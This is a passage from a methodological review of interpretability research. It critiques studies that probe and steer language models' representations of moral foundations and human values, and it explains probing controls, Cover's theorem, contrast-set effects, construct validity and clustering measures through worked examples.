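Yu and colleagues attribute this clustering to pretraining and post-training, which they think jointly reward compliance. But it is hard to see how predicting web text would reward compliance, and fairness is already closer to authority than to care in six of the seven base models, which have had no post-training. Perhaps people on Reddit argue about fairness mostly when they are complaining about courts, police and bosses. The mismatch with the theory doesn't mean the models are unlike people, since, as Yu and colleagues point out, the theory's two groups don't appear consistently in questionnaire data from different cultures.

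They also conclude that separate directions support the view that morality consists of several distinct concerns rather than only harm. They reason that if morality were only about harm, the foundations should have shared a single direction. But a model could represent five kinds of harm separately, just as it can tell burns from knife wounds although both are injuries.

### Six probes in the OLMo models

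Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for six foundations in three base models from the OLMo family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation. Each pair has a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The probes were trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other 8.

In OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, and the lowest score at any layer was 14 sentences out of 16. With a test this small, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. These scores are higher than the 56% to 61% on Reddit mostly because this test is easier, since the probes were trained on short, tidy sentences and tested on similar ones.

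A probe can classify well and still have an unreliable direction, so Reblitz-Richardson refitted each one 200 times on random resamples of its training pairs. From layer 6 upwards, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with the original, with one marginal exception. At those layers, the directions for the six foundations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26 with each other, and every pair was positive. The model therefore represents the foundations as distinct but related. Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern integration and attributes it to a component that all six directions share. Six non-moral concepts probed in the same way did not have this component.

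The overlap appears early in training. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B. Before any training, the average cosine similarity was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. After 5,000 steps, the similarity had risen to 0.34 and the probes were 97% accurate. By step 36,000, it had fallen to 0.29 while accuracy had hardly changed, so the model's representations of the foundations were still slowly becoming more distinct. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that text prediction alone is enough to produce moral categories.

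The foundations showed no sign of forming the theory's two groups. At layer 7, the average similarity was 0.265 between foundations in the same group and 0.260 between foundations in different groups. There are ten ways to split six foundations into two sets of three, and the theory's split never ranked higher than fourth. The test was weak, however, because even a first-place ranking would happen by chance one time in ten, which misses the usual standard of one in twenty.

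When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the directions at each layer, the most consistent result was that care and sanctity were grouped together, at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model links them because both concern protecting something vulnerable, a person in one case and something sacred in the other. The similarity scores give this explanation little support. The similarity between care and sanctity was 0.23 at layer 7 and 0.20 at layer 15, below the average of 0.26 for all pairs. They are also the two foundations with the lowest average similarity to the rest. The clustering method has to assign every direction to a cluster, so it may have grouped these two because neither fitted anywhere else.

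The study then moves from single foundations to dilemmas. In one of them, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony, so care conflicts with authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, using 20 dilemmas per pair and matching neutral sentences. If the model built this kind of dilemma purely out of care and authority, the new direction would lie in the plane that contains those two arrows. To measure how much of it does, we take the shadow that the new arrow casts on the plane and square its length:

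S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane‖²

A score of 1 would mean that the direction lies entirely in the plane, and 0 that it is perpendicular to the plane. At the best layer for each pair, S averaged 0.12, compared with 0.04 for planes made from foundations that weren't in the dilemma. Much of the remaining 88% may come from differences in style, since the dilemmas read like little stories and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements.

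Within the plane, the two foundations contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the tension between them and hasn't already resolved it. I think this reads too much into the result, because the probe only had to detect that a text was a dilemma. A model that always sided with the patient would still have to represent the rule the nurse was breaking, so the two foundations could contribute just as equally.

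Reblitz-Richardson also tried removing foundation directions from the 7B model. Removing one disturbed the model's continuations for that foundation more than for the others, and adding it had the opposite effect. Reblitz-Richardson did not compare these effects with those of random directions, though, and treats the result as preliminary.

### Why the two studies describe different structures

Both studies start from Moral Foundations Theory but differ at almost every other step. One describes sanctity as isolated, while the other pairs it with care.

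| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 base and post-trained models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 3 base models, 1 to 7 billion parameters |
| Contrast set | Breaches of convention, or another foundation | Neutral sentences on the same topic |
| Activation | Last token | Average over tokens |
| Direction | Difference in means | Probe weights |
| Closeness of two foundations | How poorly their Reddit posts separate | Cosine similarity of their directions |

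The choice of contrast texts may matter most. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, one for how serious the wrongdoing is and one that is high for care and low for authority. Care texts average (3, 2), authority texts (3, −2), breaches of convention (2, 0) and neutral texts (0, 0). If we subtract the neutral average from the care and authority averages, the two resulting directions have a cosine similarity of 0.38. If we subtract the average for breaches of convention instead, most of the seriousness cancels out and the similarity drops to −0.6. If we contrast care directly with authority, as Yu and colleagues do to map the foundations, the seriousness cancels out completely. So Yu and colleagues' models could also have the shared component that Reblitz-Richardson reports, even though their map wouldn't show it.

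The directions also depend on the texts used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a second set of directions to 30 of the original Moral Foundations Vignettes and compared them with the first set in OLMo-2 7B. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. These are higher than chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions, but the two "authority" directions are still nearly at right angles. Some of the difference is noise, because there were only five vignettes per foundation. Still, anyone who reports a model's "authority direction" should say which texts it came from.

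The choice between a probe and a difference in means also affects how similar the moral foundations appear. At the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average similarity among the six foundations is 0.22 with probes and 0.41 with differences in means, which keep more of what the foundations share.

The two measures of closeness also capture slightly different things. Cosine similarity compares two directions without using any new text, while Yu and colleagues' measure depends on how well a direction fitted to short scenes works on Reddit posts. When that direction fails to separate loyalty from authority, the model may be treating them alike, or the direction may not carry over to Reddit posts.

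The two studies' detailed results agree better than their summaries do. At layers 7 and 15 of OLMo-2 1B, as in most of Yu and colleagues' models, loyalty and authority are the closest pair, fairness is closer to authority than to care, and care and sanctity are at the edges. Neither study finds the theory's two groups. Agreement between such different methods is better evidence than either study alone, but it could still reflect how people write about these subjects in English, since all the models learned from a lot of English text.

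### Schwartz's values and other lists

Schwartz's circle predicts more than Moral Foundations Theory, because it specifies which values oppose each other. Jin and colleagues fitted a probe direction for each of the ten values in Llama-2-7b-chat and compared the directions at layer 15. Values from the same part of the circle tended to have similar directions, as the circle predicts. But so did some opposed values, such as security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with ours.

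This result is more surprising because the negative texts for security show characters acting on the opposite value, with typical words such as "freely" and "unpredictability". That sounds a lot like self-direction, so the direction for security should point away from the one for self-direction. Perhaps the positive texts for every value have something else in common, such as a character presented as sensible or admirable. The directions would then share that component, much as the moral foundations share one.

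Jin and colleagues also checked what their directions stood for, this time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by finding the words that each one makes more likely. The achievement direction gave "perseverance" and "persistence", and the hedonism direction gave "indulge" and "treats". For benevolence, the top ten were variations on "volunteer" and a few fragments of computer code. Benevolence covers much more than volunteering, so this direction may be narrower than its label.

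Steering with these directions is nevertheless effective. Three people judged whether answers from Llama-2-7b-chat put the target value first. Depending on the judge, 79% to 87% of the steered answers did so, compared with 30% to 43% when the researchers only told the model to play someone who held the value. Steering also worked when they told the model to play someone who rejected the value. These results are useful to a developer who wants to control a model, but they provide little evidence about which values the model would express without intervention.

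Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, investigated whether a direction learned from abstract statements also works in concrete situations. They cite Schwartz but use their own list of ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Their training texts are short explanations of general statements, such as a claim that patriotism unites diverse people, mixed with explanations of unrelated sentences. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value, and the probe learned to predict these scores using

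P(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

where ReLU turns negative totals into 0. Averaging over all the tokens gives a score for the whole text.

The researchers then applied the probes to stories in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In one story, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, which a reader would recognise as curiosity although the word never appears. Probes scored highest on stories about the value they were trained to detect, typically 20% to 32% higher than the nearest mismatch. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than vocabulary. The unrelated training sentences described scenes such as a breeze blowing through a park, so a probe could have done well in training just by detecting abstract language. But that wouldn't help it tell stories about curiosity from stories about courage.

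The probes also worked on the models' reasoning about decisions, but this was an easier test than it sounds. The prompt asked the models to analyse each situation only from the perspective of human values, so their answers probably contained plenty of the abstract language the probes had trained on.

When Zhang and colleagues steered models towards a value, the models became more likely to classify a story as involving that value and to choose the action that matched it, such as a treasure hunt over a piano class. But when the text was an abstract description of the value, steering had no significant effect on whether the models classified the value as relevant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may serve as "stable anchors" inside the model.

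They also mention a more mundane possibility, which I find more convincing. The models were already almost certain about the abstract texts. Steering that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 99.9% only to about 99.96%. For the stories and the choices, the researchers had removed cases where the model was this certain, so steering could change the probabilities more.

Zhang and colleagues removed the most one-sided choices and kept those on which the model was closer to undecided. This was a sensible way to study steering, but it limits what we can learn from the experiment about the models' own values. If a model is almost certain to choose the treasure hunt without steering, its choice may reflect something it values.

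## How can a search for human categories confirm itself?

Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson each started from a list that fixed how many moral directions they would find. Later steps in a top-down search can also guarantee their results, though less obviously. For most of these steps, there is a check that would make the result informative.

### What the list leaves out

Suppose a model had a strong, separate category for wasting other people's time. An annotator using Moral Foundations Theory would have to label an example about a colleague who is always late as fairness or care, or leave it out. Probes trained on these labels would then find a slightly odd fairness direction, and nothing would indicate that a category was missing.

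Reblitz-Richardson's study of dilemmas shows that a list of moral categories can also affect how researchers interpret what it misses. Averaged over layers, a dilemma's own two foundations account for about 9% of its direction, and all six foundations account for only 11%. Reblitz-Richardson calls the rest "genuinely extra-moral". Much of it probably is, since the dilemmas differ in style from the other sentences. But if the six foundations don't cover all of morality, part of the rest could be a moral concern that isn't on the list.

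Researchers can check the list of six foundations by removing all six directions from the activations and training a new probe to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. If the probe fails, the list covers whatever separated the two sets. If it succeeds, researchers can read the texts that score highest and judge whether the probe is detecting another moral concern, a style, or the same six foundations stored along other directions.

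### Sixty-four sentences in 2,048 dimensions

A probe's accuracy on its own training sentences can be worthless as evidence, for a reason that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. His theorem counts how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count for boundaries through the origin. A probe's constant b frees its boundary from the origin, which is worth one extra dimension. For p points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a probe can fit is therefore

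C = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose d)]

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The points must be in general position, which on graph paper means that no three lie on one line.

There are 2³ = 8 ways to label three points on graph paper as "fairness" or "not fairness". The formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a straight line can separate the two labels in every case. Four points have 16 labellings, but the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so there are two that a line can't separate. If the points are the corners of a square, these are the two labellings in which one pair of opposite corners is "fairness" and the other pair is "not fairness".

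Every labelling fits as long as there are no more than d + 1 points. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 64 sentences, each represented by 2,048 numbers, so the limit is 2,049 points. With 64 points, the terms in the brackets add up to 2⁶³, so C is 2⁶⁴, the total number of possible labellings. Even 63 dimensions would be enough to fit them all. With 2,048 dimensions, it would take 4,098 sentences to make half of all labellings impossible to fit.

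Only a probe's results on new sentences count as evidence. A probe fitted to labels assigned by coin toss would get about half of 16 new sentences right, and would have one chance in 65,536 of getting them all right. The moral probes got all 16 right at their best layers, so they had learned some real difference between the two sets of sentences.

### Control tasks

New sentences aren't a complete safeguard, because they usually share words and topics with the old ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much this can matter. They studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always have tag 17. Since the tags mean nothing,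 a probe has to memorise which tag goes with which word. The measure of interest is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have reached most of its part-of-speech accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective. Studies of moral concepts often report the layer with the best score, which may not be the most selective one.

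A control task for fairness could assign labels at random by topic. For example, a coin toss might give every sentence about exams one label and every sentence about hospitals the other. If a probe learned these labels and applied them correctly to new sentences about exams and hospitals, topic might also partly explain its success with fairness.

Shuffling the labels of individual sentences would be a much weaker control. Nothing would then connect the training labels to the test labels, so any probe would score about 50%. The shuffled controls in *Refit the Probe* (2026) score at chance, while the real probes reach nearly 100%. This control can catch leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't rule out that the real probes rely on a shortcut.

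*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a better design. Its probes predict whether an internal state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model solve a task directly. Early states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

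Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one. But they assume that a model's activations hold no information about random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after testing a probe that scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that the probe was unusually selective. Activations do record which word the model is processing, and the random tag depends only on that word. As an alternative, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that would let someone with the activations reconstruct the labels. Arbitrary labels need a long message even when a probe can eventually learn them.

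Reblitz-Richardson uses two other safeguards. Both sentences in a pair share a topic, and the same probes scored 51% on the model before training, so the sentences and the probes can't have produced the accuracy by themselves. Vocabulary could still explain it, because in the trained OLMo-2 1B, every probe got at least 15 of 16 sentences right at the first layer, where the model has had little chance to combine words into larger meanings.

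### Readable distinctions

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for six concepts unrelated to morality: sentiment, register (how formal a text is), grammaticality, tense, number (singular or plural) and topic. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layers, as the moral probes did. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model's moral outlook is built from categories like care and sanctity.

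A supermarket worker could learn to point out every product made in Italy, even if no aisle is arranged by country. To find out how the aisles are arranged, someone has to look at which products are next to each other. Reblitz-Richardson similarly clustered OLMo-2 7B's activations for the moral sentences without using the labels. The best layer scored 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the clusters match the foundations and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce.

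So the foundations are readable, but they aren't the main way the model sorts these sentences. The clusters were weak in general, though, so the test didn't reveal a better arrangement either.

### Structure from the contrast texts

The main evidence that the model's moral concepts belong together is that their directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.26. That number depends heavily on the neutral sentences. For example, six unrelated concepts and the neutral texts could each have a vector of length one, with all seven vectors at right angles to each other. Subtracting the neutral vector from each concept vector makes the six results similar, because they all now contain the same subtracted vector. Any two of them have a dot product of 1, and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

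Reblitz-Richardson measured this effect with probe directions in OLMo-2 1B.

| Six concepts | Neutral sentences | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | A matched set for each concept | 0.013 |
| Moral foundations | A matched set for each foundation | 0.26 |
| Non-moral | One set of 40 shared by all | 0.53 |

The non-moral concepts in the last row look twice as unified as the moral foundations, entirely because of the shared neutral sentences. With matched sentences, their similarity almost disappears. The moral foundations also had matched sentences, so their similarity of 0.26 must come from something else.

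The shared component could be emotion. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts, and a model could represent all of them partly as upsetting. The non-moral set included sentiment, but a single emotional concept among five unemotional ones can't show whether several emotional concepts would overlap. The missing control is a set of concepts that are emotional but not moral, such as a frightening storm, a burnt dinner or a surprise reunion, each with its own neutral counterparts. If the overlap between their directions also averaged about 0.26, the shared component would probably be emotion. Reblitz-Richardson calls a control of this kind the easiest way to settle the matter, but did not run it.

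Yu and colleagues checked the emotional tone of their scenes with a program that scores vocabulary. Loyalty scenes scored more positive than breaches of convention, and authority scenes scored more negative, so the foundations don't share one negative tone. But a vocabulary score may miss what upsets a reader, such as a girl laughing at another student's mistake.

The shared-neutral effect also weakens one of Reblitz-Richardson's replications, in which the directions from 30 of the original Moral Foundations Vignettes overlapped, with an average similarity of up to 0.62. This analysis subtracted the same neutral baseline from all six foundations, so six unrelated concepts would probably have overlapped too.

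### Texts written to fit the theory

Language models wrote most of the sentences in both studies. Their training data almost certainly included descriptions of Moral Foundations Theory, and Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a definition of each foundation. When they asked for scenes of emotional harm, they ruled out authority roles and conflicts between groups, and told the model to avoid family, close friends and hierarchies.

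These rules make sense for producing pure examples of care, but they also make care and authority easier to separate, because a direction that contrasts the two can partly reflect whether the scene includes a boss or a teacher. In ordinary life, the two concerns often occur together, as when a teacher humiliates a pupil.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers who generate materials this way to get expert reviews, collect ratings and confirm that the materials have the intended effect. Yu and colleagues meet much of this standard. Experts reviewed their new scenes, and 39 participants rated a sample of them about as wrong as the originals (3.31 compared with 3.45 on a five-point scale). These checks show that the scenes are good examples of the theory's categories, but they can't show that a model would use those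 categories for texts that nobody wrote to fit them.

A better test uses texts by people who weren't thinking about the theory, and the Reddit posts come close. However, Yu and colleagues started with 61,200 posts and kept only those that annotators had confidently given a single label. This removed posts that mix two concerns, which would be the hardest to sort into foundations. The modest separation they found on Reddit therefore comes from posts that are easier to sort.

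Reblitz-Richardson tested the probe directions on dilemmas, and the directions ranked the moral text above its neutral version in more than 90% of pairs. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the dilemmas and the training sentences, so the directions could reflect that model's habits in writing about morality.

### Steering and the questionnaire

Yu and colleagues scored their steered models with the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so both the steering direction and the measure of success came from moral foundations theory. Steering a model towards care makes it agree more with statements about care, but the same could happen with any topic that has its own questionnaire. Lin (2027) adds in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model may have seen questionnaire items in training and may respond by recognising them.

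The choice of layer also makes a positive result more likely, because the researchers picked one where the score rose steeply and in nearly a straight line. A small push in almost any direction changes a model's answers in roughly a straight line. For a random direction, the score should rise at about half the layers, so a model with 32 layers offers many chances to find a layer where it does. Success in 68 of 70 combinations is therefore impressive only if random directions succeed much less often under the same selection. The largest effects, such as the one in the post-trained Mistral-7B, are harder to explain this way.

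The transfer to other questionnaires is a better test, because Yu and colleagues chose the layer before looking at those scores. The 76% success rate for steering from authority towards care covers six Schwartz outcomes in each of 14 models, but these 84 results are not independent. Two of the six outcomes combine other values, and the results within a model tend to succeed or fail together. Universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity all moved in the right direction in eight models and in the wrong direction in one. Some of the successes are also tiny. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B counts as a success for benevolence, although the strongest steering raised its score by only about 0.0002 points.

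Even a large and reliable transfer to Schwartz's values would give only limited support to Moral Foundations Theory. Two of Schwartz's values are benevolence, which is about helping people, and conformity, which is about following rules. Any direction from obeying to helping should therefore raise benevolence and lower conformity, whichever theory it came from.

The question about political ideology is a more independent test because it didn't mention care or authority. Models were predicted to become more liberal, but only four did, while four didn't move and six became more conservative. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that post-training suppresses political answers. But four of the six models that became more conservative were base models, so post-training can't explain their shift. The transfer results make it likely that the direction captures more than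 the wording of one questionnaire, but they don't show that the model's values fall into the theory's categories.

### Tests with only one possible outcome

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the foundations form two groups, which could turn out to be false. But Reblitz-Richardson's test of this prediction could not have supported the theory at the usual 0.05 threshold. There are only ten possible splits, so the p-value (the probability of doing at least that well by chance) can't fall below 0.10.

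The p-values in OLMo-2 1B ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, which doesn't support the theory, but we don't know how strong a grouping the test could have missed. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and adds that nobody checked whether the test detects a deliberately planted grouping. More categories would also help. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality, as the 2023 revision does, would give seven foundations and 35 ways to divide them into groups of three and four. A grouping that ranked first would then have a p-value of about 0.03.

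Other measurements would give about the same result even if the model had learned no moral categories. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the six directions span five effective dimensions at every layer, meaning they don't collapse into one general moral detector. But the calculation first subtracts the directions' average, which leaves at most five dimensions, and six random directions would also span about five. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the directions from the model before training did too.

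The overall verdict of "integration" was also hard to avoid, because only an average similarity near 0 or near 1 would have ruled it out. The paper's introduction sets a stricter condition, that the angles should reflect relationships known from moral psychology. The study tested one such relationship and the angles didn't reflect it, but the verdict was still "integration".

### What would count as support?

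Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, people with high scores should seem tense to their friends, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should depend on career plans. Results that fit only one explanation help show what the test measures.

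Construct validation, as Cronbach and Meehl describe it, starts with a theory that connects a trait to other traits and to behaviour. A test gains support as a measure of the trait when those connections hold. Accurate probes for care and fairness in a language model are therefore only a start, because the relations that the theory predicts between them should hold as well. Neither moral foundations study found the predicted groups.

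A failed prediction may mean that the directions are poor measures, or that the theory describes people but not models. But Cronbach and Meehl insist that nobody can keep defending a claim through repeated negative results. Yu and colleagues are more lenient. They take the separate directions as support for theories that divide morality into several concerns, yet they say the missing groups, which human data don't consistently show either, are no evidence for or against Moral Foundations Theory as an account of people. It is hard to see how the separation of a model's concepts can support a theory of human morality if their arrangement can't count against one.

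### A contest between theories

The most direct remedy is to compare Moral Foundations Theory with rival theories. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues proposed one rival, morality-as-cooperation, which derives seven kinds of moral rule from problems of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. The two theories classify some texts differently. A neighbour who never returns a favour and a brother who takes more than his share of an inheritance both violate fairness in the older version of Moral Foundations Theory, but morality-as-cooperation puts them in separate categories. Someone who eats a disgusting meal in private may violate sanctity in Moral Foundations Theory, but morality-as-cooperation has no category for sanctity.

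A fair test would start with moral texts that people wrote for their own purposes, such as complaints, apologies and requests for advice, and keep the ones that mix several concerns. Two teams would label the same texts, each using a different theory's categories. Before looking at any activations, supporters of each theory would write down which categories they expect to be close together.

The researchers would also need random groupings of the same texts. These should keep texts on the same topic together, for example by putting all the texts about inheritance in one randomly chosen category, because completely random groups would be too easy to beat. The researchers should compare each theory with random groupings that have the same number of categories, since seven categories will usually account for more variation than six. Suppose the average random grouping into six accounts for 7%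 of the variation in a model's activations and the moral foundations account for 8%. The foundations would then add very little, however accurate their probes were. A theory would do well if it clearly beat the random groupings, its predicted relations held, and both results appeared again in texts from another source.

Neither of the two moral foundations studies made such a comparison. Reblitz-Richardson mentions morality-as-cooperation but calls the choice of Moral Foundations Theory pragmatic, because it offers a manageable number of directions and a prediction to test. Yu and colleagues list the Theory of Dyadic Morality, which reduces moral judgement to perceived harm, among the frameworks they haven't tried.

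### The case for labelled questions

Defenders of top-down search can reply that testing a specific hypothesis requires labels. If a hospital wants to know whether a model distinguishes a patient's refusal of treatment from a patient's confusion, someone has to collect examples of both. An algorithm without labels might never produce that distinction, and that wouldn't show that the model lacks it. Labelled comparisons can also produce evidence against a hypothesis. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire about attitudes to the church, which its designers tested on churchgoers and people who didn't attend. If the two groups had scored the same, that would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire.

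This reply is right about hypotheses, and the moral foundations studies support it. Their most surprising finding is that fairness is often closer to authority than to care, which nobody could have found without labels for all three. The reply is less persuasive as a defence of the list, because labels let researchers test whether a model distinguishes fairness from care, but a successful test doesn't show that these are the categories that matter most in the model.

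Cronbach and Meehl also describe how people can come to trust a measure over the human judgement it started from. People first knew temperature by touch, and they trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Later they trusted the thermometer even when it disagreed with touch, because its readings fitted other facts better, such as the steady melting points of substances. Human moral categories could be a similar starting point for studying models. But researchers are unlikely to trust a fairness probe over its human labels as long as they judge the probe by how well it agrees with those labels.

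## How do clustering and sparse autoencoders find concepts without labels?

Clustering and sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but both rely on assumptions about a model's activations. Clustering assumes that related texts have activations close together, and a sparse autoencoder assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set. The quantity each method minimises also largely determines what it finds.

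### K-means

In k-means, a widely used clustering algorithm, the researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the activations. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The quantity it reduces is

J = average of ‖h − μ‖²

where h is an activation and μ is the centre of its group. J is the variance that remains inside the groups. Different starting centres can lead to different groups, so researchers usually run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest J.

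Suppose four activations have only one number each: 1, 2, 9 and 10. With one group, the centre is 5.5 and J is 16.25. With two groups, k-means puts 1 with 2 and 9 with 10, which lowers J to 0.25. With four groups, J is 0 because every point is its own centre. The lowest possible J never rises as k increases, so we can't use it to determine how many groups there are.

Researchers often choose k by the silhouette score instead. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

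s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For the point at 2, a is 1 and b is 7.5, so s is 0.87. A score near 1 means that a point is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a score near 0 means that it is about as close to another group as to its own. The average over the four points is 0.87 with two groups and 0.43 with three (a point alone in its group scores 0), so the researcher would choose two. The score can only be calculated for two or more groups, so choosing the highest average can never lead to the answer that there are no groups.

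A different measure, adjusted mutual information (AMI), compares the groups with labels that the algorithm never used. Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing a text's group reduces our uncertainty about its label. Even random groups reduce it a little, so AMI subtracts the average reduction from random groups of the same sizes:

AMI = (MI − chance) / (U − chance)

Here U is the average of the uncertainty about the group and the uncertainty about the label. MI equals U only when groups and labels match exactly, so AMI is 1 for a perfect match, and it averages 0 for random groups.

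### Moral sentences without their labels

K-means and spectral clustering, which groups points connected by chains of close neighbours, both produced clusters of moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B that barely matched the moral foundations. Reblitz-Richardson chose the number of clusters, from two to eight, by silhouette score. The highest AMI between clusters and foundations was 0.032, at layer 11 of 32, and at most layers it was close to zero or slightly negative. The silhouette scores were only 0.06 to 0.08.

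Having only two groups would explain very little of the shortfall. Two groups can't match six foundations exactly, but AMI would still have been about 0.56 if one group had held all the individualizing foundations and the other all the binding ones.

Probes, by contrast, detect every foundation almost perfectly, although the detailed accuracy figures are for two other OLMo models. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to clustering picking up a moral component that all the foundations share. That explanation is hard to accept because every sentence in the analysis was moral, so a shared component could divide the sentences only if some had much more of it than others.

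The probes also had a different task, distinguishing one foundation's sentences from neutral ones, whereas the clusters would have had to separate care from fairness. A probe trained to tell the foundations apart would be a closer comparison, but even if it were perfect, clustering could still miss the foundations.

### How a probe and k-means can disagree

In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers. The first is about +1 for texts about care and −1 for texts about fairness. The second is about +10 for formal writing and −10 for casual writing, and half the texts on each foundation are formal. Both numbers vary at random from text to text, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A formal text about care might be at (1.1, 9.8) and a casual one at (0.9, −10.1).

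A probe trained on the foundation labels would use only the first number. It would misclassify about one text in 3.5 million, because random variation would have to move that number five standard deviations to pass 0.

K-means has no labels to show which number matters, so it could group the texts in several ways. The total variance is 101.08 per text. Register (formal or casual) contributes 100, the foundation contributes 1, and random variation contributes 0.04 for each of the two numbers.

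| Groups | Variance left (J) | Silhouette score | AMI with the foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, casual | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Care, fairness | 100.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| All four combinations | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

If the researcher asks for two groups, k-means splits the texts by register, because this removes 100 units of variance per text, while a split by foundation would remove only 1. Four groups would reveal the foundations, but they have a lower silhouette score than two. A researcher who chose k by that score would therefore choose two groups and miss the foundations, even though they are perfectly readable.

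A researcher who knew about register could delete the second number, and k-means would then find care and fairness immediately. Reblitz-Richardson did something similar with directions. When the six foundation directions were clustered with the 15 directions for dilemmas, the foundations formed one cluster and the dilemmas another, probably because they differed in style. Reblitz-Richardson then kept only the part of each direction that lay in the space spanned by the six foundations. After that, the foundations joined their own dilemmas. Sanctity, for example, was next to the dilemmas that set it against care or fairness. But this repair depended on labels, because labels had supplied the six directions.

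The register groups in the example have a silhouette score of 0.94, while the clusters from OLMo-2 7B scored below 0.1, so nothing as clear-cut as register was dividing the moral sentences. Perhaps the sentences don't form groups at all. K-means set to find two groups in the heights of a thousand adults would return tall people and short people, even though heights have no gap in the middle.

But low silhouette scores don't prove that groups are absent, because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose we delete register from the example and add 4,095 other numbers, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probe could still distinguish care from fairness almost perfectly. But two care texts would be 18.10 apart on average, and a care text and a fairness text would be 18.21 apart, so the true groups would have a silhouette score of about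 0.006.

### Variance and importance

We have no ground truth for which properties of a text OLMo-2 7B needs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built small networks for which the needed properties are known. Each network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two unrelated things about them. The easy one was whether a particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly on new examples, so they needed both pieces of information equally.

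The easy property nevertheless accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, compared with around 5% for the hard one (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). On a plot of the two axes with the most variance, the activations formed two clear clusters that matched the easy property and had almost nothing to do with the hard one. Anyone who studied only that plot would think the network computed only the easy property.

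The researchers also checked that the small share of variance affected the network's answers. In the 2024 experiments, they pushed activations along the direction for the hard property, which flipped the network's answer about that property on every example without changing any answers about the easy one. When they discarded all but the top two axes, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they restored at least two more axes.

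So the amount of variance a property takes up doesn't show how important it is to a model's output. The easy property's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while the network was learning the hard one. Properties that were common in the training data also took up more variance than equally difficult rare ones. Easier properties don't always take up more variance, though. In some image networks, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn.

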